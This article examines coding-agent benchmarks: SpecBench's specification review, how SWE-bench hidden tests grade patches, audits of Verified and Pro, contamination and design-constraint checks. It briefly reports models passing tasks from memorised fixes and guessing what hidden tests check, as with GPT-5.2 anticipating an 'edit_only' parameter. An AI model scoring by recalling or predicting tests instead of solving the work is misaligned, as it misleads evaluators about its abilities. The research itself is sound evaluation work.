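# Specification review and test-suite evaluation: measuring coding agents with and without code

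## What the two kinds of benchmark ask an agent to do

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, run commands and edit code. Researchers compare these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that share a scoring rule. Most of these benchmarks follow the pattern that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) set. The agent receives a description of a problem in an existing program and changes the code. It earns credit if the changed program passes tests that the agent could not see.

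A newer kind of benchmark tests agents without having them write or change code. In *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a design proposal for a feature that nobody has built yet and has to identify what is missing, ambiguous or wrong in it. The proposal is a specification, a written statement of what a system must do and under which constraints. A very short example is "Passwords must have at least twelve characters." Someone who reads it and asks whether spaces count is doing specification review, and the gap they have found is a specification deficiency.

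### One feature from proposal to tests

Hamblin and colleagues take their worked example from Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes divides a program into units called pods, and a scheduler picks a machine for each pod. The scheduler used to place pods strictly one at a time, which works well for a web server but poorly for training a large AI model, because the hundred pods of a training job may all need to communicate with each other before any of them can start. If the cluster has room for only sixty, those sixty sit idle on expensive hardware, and two partly placed jobs can block each other permanently. Gang scheduling solves this by placing either the whole group or none of it.

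In September 2025 contributors proposed building gang scheduling into Kubernetes. Before adding a change of that size to the code, large projects usually ask for an RFC ("request for comments"), a design proposal that maintainers discuss in public before they accept or reject it. Kubernetes calls these documents "enhancement proposals". The gang-scheduling proposal introduced an object called the Workload to record which pods belong together, and each pod would carry a reference to its Workload. If the group could not start before a timeout, all its pods would release their resources.

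The document was submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before a maintainer merges it into the project. Most pull requests contain code, but this one contained a text, and reviewers discussed it for weeks. Hamblin and colleagues extracted fifteen concerns from their comments. These included what happens if a pod refers to a Workload that does not exist or that the scheduler has not yet detected, whether the scheduler rejects or holds that pod, and how a user would find out. Reviewers also asked when the timeout starts counting and what exactly has to happen before it ends. One asked why the feature needed two separate on-off switches.

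Later documents show how these questions were settled. In the first version, announced in December 2025, the scheduler holds a pod back until its Workload exists and enough of the group's pods are waiting (Kubernetes, 2025). If it cannot then find room for the group within five minutes, it sends all the pods back to the queue. Users cannot set this timeout. The current specification, Kubernetes' *KEP-4671*, explains that most users would not know what value to choose and that the setting might be of little use later, and it links to the review thread. It also now states that a group may not exist when its pod is created. The test plan checks that a pod pointing to a missing group stays unscheduled and that it becomes free to start once the group appears. The two switches remained after the review, but the maintainers merged them a year later, in version 1.37, and called the split artificial.

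Hamblin and colleagues draw the path as four stages, from proposal to expert discussion to a final specification, and then to code and tests. The actual order was less tidy, because the maintainers redesigned the feature in February 2026, when users already had a first version, and moved each group of pods into its own object. One reason was that a single Workload tracking every group in a large job could outgrow the 1.5-megabyte limit on stored objects, and none of the fifteen concerns was about that limit. The redesigned feature reached beta, the stage before general release, in September 2026, according to Kubernetes (2026).

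### Where each benchmark enters

SpecBench gives the agent the project as it stood on the day the proposal was submitted. The agent can read the code and every earlier RFC, including the discussion of each, but it has no internet access and can't see later history. It has to raise the questions that reviewers went on to ask. Its findings may be omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies or errors. The silence about a missing Workload is an omission, and the unclear timeout is an ambiguity.

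SWE-bench starts with an issue, a bug report or feature request filed with a project, such as "the date picker crashes on 29 February". The agent submits a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add. Grading relies largely on unit tests, small programs that run one piece of code on a known input and check the result. For example, a test might give the date function 29 February 2024 and check that it returns 1 March as the next day.

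| | SWE-bench | SpecBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The text of an issue and the project's code before the fix | A design proposal, the project's code before the proposal, and all earlier RFCs with their discussions |
| What it must produce | A patch | A list of deficiencies, up to a maximum number |
| What counts as right | The patched program passes the hidden tests | A finding matches a concern that the original reviewers raised |
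| Who or what grades it | A test run | Language models that compare the two lists |

The two benchmarks test agents on different kinds of change, not on different stages of the same changes. Jimenez and colleagues drew 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, and the human-written solutions edit 33 lines on average, in fewer than two files. Few changes of that size would go through an RFC. SpecBench uses proposals from Kubernetes, React, Rust, TVM and vLLM that drew substantial expert discussion. If an agent does well on one benchmark and badly on the other, the size and fame of the projects may explain part of the gap, apart from any difference between coding and design.

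Comparing two lists of findings, as in the last row of the table, is harder than running a test because two people rarely describe a flaw in the same words. SpecBench therefore uses LLM judges, language models that grade another model's answer. On the gang-scheduling proposal, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, returned nineteen findings. The judges compared these with the gold set, the findings that count as right answers, which here are the reviewers' fifteen concerns. They accepted seven matches. One was the timeout concern, which matched a finding about what happens if some pods are already running when the time is up. No finding matched the concern about the missing Workload or the one about the two switches.

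The agent's recall, the share of the gold set that it found, is 7 of 15, or 47 percent. Its precision, the share of its findings that are correct, is harder to determine from the record. Precision is 7 of 19, or 37 percent, if the twelve unmatched findings are all wrong, and 100 percent if they are all correct. One of the twelve is that the scheduler keeps its waiting pods in memory and would lose track of them in a restart. Kubernetes does describe gang scheduling as a purely in-memory feature, so the lack of a matching reviewer comment is not enough reason to count that finding as a mistake.

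### Three tasks that are not specification review

Several other benchmarks have "specification" or "requirements" somewhere in their description and measure something else.

*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRDBench, in which the agent builds a whole Python project from a requirements document about a hundred lines long. The project is judged against that document, and the agent gets no credit for spotting a flaw in it.

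*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name to SpecBench but sets a different task. The model writes a specification as two runnable Python functions, one that checks whether a program's input is legal and one that checks whether its output is right. For the exercise "find the two numbers in this list that add up to the target", the second function checks that the program has returned two different positions and that the numbers there add up to the target. The model has to translate an intention into code, and the benchmark runs that code to grade it.

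*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to specification review, since the agent reads a project and answers questions in prose, and an LLM judge grades the answers. But the questions are about existing code (for example, where a web framework decides which function handles a request), so the answers are in the files. In specification review, the agent has to notice that an answer is missing.

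### Agents that plan before they code

When people did the designing, it mattered little whether agents could judge a design, but coding tools now have planning modes. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists a "plan" setting for Claude Code. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a mode in which the agent can only read the project and asks the user clarifying questions before it proposes a strategy. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* page explains that the Junie agent plans by producing a design document, which the user can dispute before any coding starts.

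GitHub's Spec Kit takes this furthest. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes a workflow in which the user types a short description of what they want and the agent writes the full specification. The agent then uses the specification to produce a technical plan, a list of tasks, and finally the code. GitHub now lists 30 coding agents and tools that work with the kit. A gap in the specification can pass through every later step, and if the agent also writes its tests from the specification, the tests are likely to have the same gap. Someone has to catch the gap early. That may be the user, but a user who wanted to avoid the details may not review them well.

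SpecBench covers only part of this work. Hamblin and colleagues split reasoning about specifications into finding deficiencies and revising the text to remove them, and the first version of the benchmark measures only how well an agent finds deficiencies. A planning agent also has to write the specification and then review its own work, which may well be harder than reviewing someone else's.

### The charge against test-based benchmarks

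Hamblin and colleagues built SpecBench because they believe benchmarks like SWE-bench assume a "perfect specification", meaning requirements so precise that a fixed set of tests can determine whether the work is correct. They also say that tasks in which an agent produces no code reveal different abilities from those SWE-bench emphasizes. Both claims are about what scores mean, and the apparent difference between the tasks is not enough to establish either.

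Suppose, for example, that an agent had been told to implement the September 2025 gang-scheduling proposal. The reviewers read the text as leaving open whether the scheduler should hold a pod whose group is missing or reject it. An agent that chose rejection would pass the test that such a pod stays unscheduled, but fail the test that the pod can start once the group appears. This would be scored as a coding failure, although the fault lay in the proposal.

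The original SWE-bench gives its agents issues as users wrote them, 195 words long on average. Jimenez and colleagues filtered these issues by whether the tests ran properly, but did not check that the text was complete. The tests determine the score even when an issue leaves out something they check, so the benchmark treats incomplete specifications as if they were complete.

Later benchmarks tried to close that gap by repairing the text or dropping the tasks where it fell short. For SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, the SWE-bench project had human annotators check that every task had a clear description and correct tests. Hamblin and colleagues point out that SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, adds requirements to remove ambiguity. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a stricter filter, in which three models from different families read each specification next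 to the hidden tests. The filter kept only the 4,404 specifications that all three models judged adequate. This is fairer to the agent, but it also makes the charge more accurate, since the remaining tasks leave little to question.

But the charge doesn't apply to every benchmark that runs tests, because a benchmark can use hidden tests without giving the agent a complete request. *RepoMAS* (2026) names two benchmarks, SWE-Together and ICAE-Bench, in which new requirements come up in conversation while the agent is coding. *SWE-Clar* (2026) starts with a deliberately incomplete request. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent can ask a simulated client about what is missing, and acceptance tests then check the software it delivers.

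In *SWE-Clar*, the full requirements exist before the agent starts. The simulated client has them and the tests check for them, so the agent has to find out requirements that are already settled. By contrast, nobody knew the answers to some of the Kubernetes reviewers' questions. The proposal had "TBD" in place of the Workload's status fields, and it included two incompatible ways of assigning pods to groups without choosing between them.

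## How SWE-bench's hidden tests judge a patch, and where they judge wrongly

Every SWE-bench task comes from a merged pull request in a Python project. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. In each one they kept, the changes to the test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution.

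Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once on the old code and once with the gold patch applied, to sort them into two types. A test that failed before the fix and passed after it is a fail-to-pass test, which detects the problem. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks behaviour that the fix should not change. They discarded every task without at least one fail-to-pass test. The median task in the final set has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

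### From issue to verdict

After the agent writes a patch from the issue text and the old code, the scoring program resets the project to its state just before the human fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. It then checks the log for the result of each test on the two lists, fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. The patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

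SWE-bench gives no partial credit. Suppose an agent stops the date picker from crashing on 29 February but breaks the display of week numbers, so one of the 51 other tests fails. The agent gets zero for the task, the same as an agent that changed nothing. Jimenez and colleagues separate these outcomes in an appendix, where the first would be "breaking resolved" and the second a "no-op", but the headline score does not.

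Under this rule, two people who run the same patch in the same environment should get the same verdict. Scoring takes some computer time, but nobody has to form an opinion about the code. The agent is also free, at least in principle, to solve the problem in its own way, because the scoring program never compares its patch with the gold patch.

Keeping the environment the same takes some care. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. It also deletes all project history from after the date of the issue, since an agent could otherwise look up the human fix there. The scoring program can also misread its own log. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that when a test's entry ran over two lines, the program often mistook a comment for the test's name. One Django task, for example,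 listed "Regression for #9362" among the tests that must pass. The paper found such errors in 271 of Verified's 500 tasks, and a corrected log reader exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

### Verified and Pro

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks. Scores rose over the following year, but some tasks turned out to be nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out. The hidden test therefore checks that the program issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that contributors agreed on in the pull request discussion. The issue contains neither the decision nor the wording, and the agent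 can't see the discussion.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team set out to remove tasks whose descriptions were too vague to work from or whose tests would reject valid solutions. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each task from 0 to 3 for each fault. They removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3 for either fault. By this strict standard, 38.3 percent of the tasks had vague descriptions and 61.1 percent had unfair tests. Together with other problems, these faults removed 68.3 percent of the sample. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder.

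GPT-4o, which had resolved 16 percent of the original benchmark, resolved 33.2 percent of Verified. Part of the increase could come from a shift towards easier tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks. The reviewers were looking for tests that fail good patches, and could report tests that pass bad ones only in a free-text box for other problems.

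SWE-bench Pro instead dealt with vague tasks by adding the missing details. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with human solutions that average 107 lines across four files. They published 731 of the tasks and kept the rest private, including 276 from code bought from startups. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an "interface" that names the functions the tests will call. People consulted the tests when writing the requirements, so if a test checks for a particular error message, a requirement gives that message. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include the name of a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and what to do when Google returns two results for one book.

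Deng and colleagues also ran two models without these additions. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent, although the problem statement alone is supposed to be enough to solve the task. They attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions. That probably explains most of it, but without the requirements an agent may also overlook cases it should have handled, and the tests are right to reject those patches. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

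### Four faults

Neither repair was complete. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro, sorts the remaining faults into four groups.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests check a detail of the implementation that the task leaves open | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check behaviour that the task doesn't mention and that an agent can't reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
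| Low-coverage tests | The tests cover only part of what the task asks for | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the task fail |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) works through a task with overly strict tests, pylint-4551. Pylint looks for mistakes in Python code and comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add type hints to show what type a value should have, as in `a: str` for text. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores these hints and "would like to see something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

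The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could put the same logic in an existing function, or in a new one called `read_type_hint`, and produce a good diagram. But Python would hit an import error before running any test in the file, and the patch would fail. Although Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks whose tests call newly created functions, because even a human developer couldn't be expected to guess an arbitrary name, they missed this one.

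The tests for sympy-18199 check things that the task doesn't ask for. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, it should return 0, because 289 is 17 × 17.

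The pull request that made this small fix also resolved two other issues and extended the function to composite moduli, where p isn't prime. The hidden tests cover all of this, but the task description contains only the issue about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The omission looks like an accident of data collection, since Jimenez and colleagues meant to combine the texts of all the issues that a pull request resolves.

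When hidden tests cover too little, incorrect patches can pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives the example of django-10973, where the task is to change how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The new method uses an environment variable, which has to be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches by agents didn't, so they would fail for anyone who had entered a password such as 12345 as a number. All 25 passed because the hidden test tried only a text password.

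It's harder to say whether a stronger test would be fair. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Testing one would improve coverage, but it would also add a requirement that the agent has to infer. A careful engineer who knows how environment variables work might well think of it. Auditors have to judge, task by task, how much a competent engineer should infer, and therefore whether a case like this counts as low coverage or as an unstated requirement.

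### What the two audits counted

By early 2026 the top score on Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks: 35.5 percent had tests that were too strict, 18.8 percent had tests that checked behaviour the task didn't mention, and 5.1 percent had other problems.

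The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the 500 in Verified. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but the audit gives no reason to think that most of Verified is broken. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. This sample is useful for finding tests that reject correct patches, but not for finding tests that are too lenient, since a model would rarely fail those.

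An earlier estimate was lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 invalid, and estimated the whole benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's count of 82 is already well above that, and it comes from a larger sample with more reviewers per task. Epoch AI, which published the earlier estimate, still quotes it on its SWE-bench Verified page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

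OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited Pro, in July 2026 according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, based on the task texts, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each one inside its repository, and the final decision fell to a researcher, who judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each one, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1 percent. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it retracted its recommendation.

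These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4 percent for Verified. They could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers find out how many wrong patches have passed the tests by writing additional tests and running them on patches that have already passed. An audit of tasks can show that the tests are weak, but not how many wrong patches they have accepted.

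In *UTBoost*, an early attempt from 2025, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new tests, ran them on the gold patch and the agents' patches, and checked by hand wherever the results differed. In one case, an issue in the plotting library seaborn asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in x and y. The project's own test removed values from both at once. When the new test removed a value from x alone, a patch that had passed the project's test raised an error.

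They found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests. Of the 584 passing patches agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 were wrong. Across Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite, the new tests and the corrected log reader exposed 345 wrong patches. On Verified's leaderboard, 24.4 percent of the entries changed rank.

The successor project, *SWE-ABS*, rejected far more patches because it tested them more thoroughly. GPT-5 first writes tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never run. It then writes deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that still pass all the tests, and a new test to catch each one. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches, almost 20 percent, while those from *UTBoost* rejected only 105. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it fell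 from first place to fifth.

Some of those rejections could be unfair, since a new test can be too strict in the same way as an old one. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks and found that their own tests for 53 of them depended on details of the gold patch. The figures above use the corrected tests. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15 percent. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises earlier manual studies that found smaller shares, 12.75 percent for one agent and an average of 7.8 percent for three others. The share found probably depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked.

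Pro is harder than Verified, but its tests are no better at catching mistakes. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, the new tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. These drops reflect only patches that behave incorrectly when run. Maintainers may reject patches for other reasons too, and METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

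### Models that have seen the answers

The issues, fixes and tests in SWE-bench are public, so a model may have seen them in training, which is called contamination. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats contamination separately from weak tests. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model can remember a correct fix, and a model that has never seen the task can write a wrong patch that happens to pass.

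In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing how models did on tasks from before 2023 and tasks from 2023 onward. Most models showed little difference, but none of them solved more than about 5 percent of either group, so there were few solved tasks to compare.

The evidence since then is much stronger. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified, with up to fifteen turns to try different approaches. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a Django task, reproduced details of the description word for word and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that a fix had deleted. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

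A model that can recite a fix when prompted doesn't necessarily use it while working on the task. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects to test whether familiarity raises scores. Their system rewords the issue and renames the project's own files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also shuffles the definitions within each file and rewrites the code around the bug without changing its behavior. The bug and the tests remain the same.

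Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on Verified when they worked on the disguised projects. The new names lowered scores more than any other single change. The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks newer than the models. Scores held up on those tasks, although the agents needed more steps, and this comparison makes the result convincing.

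It shows that familiarity helps, but not that the models remember the solutions. Familiarity with Django is useful even without remembering a particular fix, and Django accounts for nearly half of Verified. On the disguised projects, agents spent more than 80 percent of their extra steps exploring the code. Human experts who probed the models directly found signs of memory in more than 65 percent of the tasks for every model, but in some of these the model could only name the right file or function. For more than 18 percent of the tasks, the models recalled actual pieces of the patch or the tests. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports a consistent finding from an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models recalled file paths up to 76 percent of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53 percent for other projects.

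The same paper cites a finding by Aleithan and colleagues that for 32.67 percent of successful patches, the solution was already in the issue text or comments. Brand and Denain dispute that this is a flaw, because users often suggest a fix when they report a bug and many projects ask them to. That seems right as a description of how people report bugs, but an agent that copies a suggested fix has shown less skill than one that had to find the fix, and both get the same credit.

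AI companies now account for contamination to varying degrees. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, says it screens Verified and Pro for tasks the model may have memorised and excludes them from its headline numbers. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI still published a Pro score for GPT-5.5, with a footnote about evidence of memorisation.

### How a model can score 80 percent when 30 percent of the tasks are broken

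On SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70 percent. So the models must be passing a fair number of broken tasks, and the audit's figures give a rough minimum for how many.

A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the lower count of 200 broken tasks from the AI agents' review, it must have passed at least 56.

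Low coverage accounts for some of these passes, because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass. The engineers saw low coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. Even if the model passed all of those and every sound task, it would still need 36 more passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents' count, from tasks whose main fault should cause correct patches to fail. The real number is probably higher, since any model is unlikely to solve every sound task.

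A model can pass such a task through a lucky guess or from memory. OpenAI accepts that some models might guess `get_annotation`, which is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation. The company first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that it had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

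It is less clear how much memorization contributes to scores on Pro. Deng and colleagues chose projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on them, and when OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in Verified. No model could recite a complete gold patch, but a model that is missing only a parameter's name doesn't need to remember the whole patch.

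### Tests as a second specification

A test that checks for a particular warning message rules out exactly the same programs as a specification that requires that message. In that sense, the hidden tests are also a specification, which the agent never sees. Where the tests differ from the issue, agents get credit for guessing what the tests require.

Often the agent has to guess the answer to a design question. The scikit-learn user didn't know whether the ignored `copy` setting was a bug. The maintainers could have made it work, removed it, or phased it out with a warning, and they discussed these options before choosing. Someone reviewing a specification would get credit for raising that question. An agent working on the SWE-bench version can't ask anyone, and it gets no credit for noticing that the issue leaves the question open. It gets credit if it makes the same choice as the maintainers,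 down to the wording of the warning.

Some of this guessing takes skill. An engineer who reads the surrounding code can often tell how a project names its functions or reports its errors, and so can a good agent. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each repository so that they wouldn't call a task underspecified when the surrounding code contained the answer. An agent that passes a vague task may have understood the project well or may have seen the answer before, and its score is the same either way. It is therefore risky to infer good design judgement from a high SWE-bench score, or bad judgement from a low one.

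### Writing better tests

A defender of test-based benchmarks could reply that the problem is reusing tests written for another purpose. The contributors who wrote them wanted to check one particular change, usually their own. They had no reason to consider every other solution, and they could assume that readers had followed the discussion. Someone who writes tests for a benchmark can consider other solutions and readers who haven't seen the discussion.

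The company Datacurve has tried this with DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote every task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Models therefore have no published fix to remember, and agents can't search for one because they work without internet access. A hand-written program grades each patch by its observable behaviour, whatever the code looks like. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page also contrasts this with tests that came with an existing fix. The prompts are shorter than Pro's, but the solutions take about 5.5 times as much code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings.

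This kind of grader should avoid most of what went wrong in pylint-4551. It would run pyreverse on the user's example and check the diagram, whatever the functions were named. But its author would still have to decide what the diagram should contain. The user asked for "something like" `a : String`, while the type in the code is `str`. A grader that accepts only one of the two is too strict again, and one that accepts anything resembling a type may let mistakes through. The author can avoid the problem by stating the exact format in the task, as Pro's requirements do, but then the agent no longer has to choose the format itself.

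Better tests therefore fix much of the problem, but someone still has to check them. *SWE-ABS* includes a step meant to make its tests accept alternative solutions, yet 53 tasks still needed correction by hand. DeepSWE's short prompts could make checking harder, because they leave more for the agent to infer. In *DeepSWE*, his talk on the benchmark, Shi (2026) reports that agents omit requirements. That is a fair criticism if the requirements are in the prompt or follow clearly from the project. Otherwise, it is the same problem as in the sympy case.

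Outsiders can settle such questions only if they can see which tasks an audit rejected and why. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should include this information and a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either audit, so nobody else can recalculate scores on the roughly 500 Pro tasks it didn't find broken.

The main strength of grading only behaviour is that it is fair to unusual solutions, because how the code works doesn't affect the grade. For the same reason, the grade doesn't show whether a patch fits the project's design.

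## Whether patches that pass the tests respect a project's design

Django has a function, `lock()`, that reserves a file so that two programs don't write to it at once. If another program already holds the file, `lock()` has to report failure. This is a functional requirement, a rule about what the code must do. A rule about how many spaces begin each line is a style rule, which a formatting tool can enforce regardless of what the code is for. Django also requires that `lock()` catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error Python raises when the file is taken, not the broader `OSError`, which also covers problems such as a full disk. This is a design constraint, a project-specific rule about how a change may be made.

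*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark for measuring how often agents' patches violate a project's design constraints. In one example, an agent's patch for `lock()` caught `OSError`, which works in the ordinary case but can also hide errors unrelated to a busy file. The paper takes its definition from an international standard on requirements, under which design constraints "restrict a designer's options by imposing immovable boundaries and limits". It excludes plain bug descriptions and simple style rules, but the boundaries are blurry. For example, the paper treats the use of f-strings, a Python notation for inserting values into text, as a convention, though many programmers would call it style.

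### A fix that passed the tests and failed on PostgreSQL

Their main example is an old Django bug that produced duplicate entries in database query results. In their simplified account, a contributor fixed it by calling `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. The patch passed all the tests, and the project quickly accepted it. Developers later noticed that it didn't handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, a database Django supports, and reverted it. (To drop repeated rows, a database has to compare them, and PostgreSQL can't do that for every type of column.) The bug then stayed open for nearly ten years.

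When someone finally submitted a new pull request, the reviewers considered three solutions. One was `distinct()` again, and another was `dict.fromkeys()`, which removes the duplicates in Python after the database has returned them. They chose the third, `Exists()`, which has the database check only whether a matching record exists, so the duplicates never arise.

The bug is also a SWE-bench task. Yu, Wang and colleagues gave it to the coding agent Live-SWE-agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent's patch used `distinct()` and passed every test.

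This example shows what a test suite can overlook, but it isn't a clear example of bad design. The patch misbehaves on PostgreSQL, so a test run on PostgreSQL could have caught it, and the problem looks much like the low test coverage that auditors found in SWE-bench. Yu, Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that more tests would help but would still not capture conventions, trade-offs or the reuse of existing code.

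*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better example for that reply. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. One task, in a C++ project, is to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines, and the grading criteria require the whole message to go through the helper. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to standard error.

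Both versions print the same text, so no test of the output could distinguish them. The difference would matter only if somebody later changed the helper, for example to write to a file. The first line of each long warning would then go to the file while the rest still went to the screen.

### How SWE-Shield turns review comments into constraints

Projects rarely write down their design rules. The rules come up in code review, when a maintainer asks for a change and explains why. SWE-Shield extracts them from these reviews, covering Django and Sympy from SWE-bench Verified and four projects from SWE-bench Pro. For each issue, Yu, Wang and colleagues collected the pull request that resolved it and the twenty most similar pull requests in the same project.

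A language model extracts each design suggestion and its reason from the review threads, six comments at a time, skipping procedural remarks such as "please rebase". The system then compares the code before and after the review to check whether the contributor adopted the suggestion. It groups suggestions that address the same problem, and a model merges them into constraints. Each constraint includes a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, the conditions under which each solution applies, and sample code. This process produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and found 90.4 percent valid.

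The constraints are then linked to issues. Some links are direct, because the constraint came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue. For others, the system searches for constraints worded similarly to a description of what the human fix changed. Two annotators checked all 2,458 proposed links, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 1,787 across 495 issues, or about 3.6 per issue.

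Three language models each check a patch against every constraint and label the constraint satisfied, violated or neutral. Neutral means the constraint doesn't apply to what the patch did. For instance, a rule about how to call a certain function is irrelevant to a patch that doesn't call it. A verdict of satisfied or violated needs at least two of the three votes, and anything else counts as neutral.

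The benchmark reports three rates, each a share of issues:

- The satisfaction rate counts patches that satisfy every constraint that applies to them, provided at least one does.
- The violation rate counts patches that violate at least one.
- The neutral rate counts patches to which no constraint applies.

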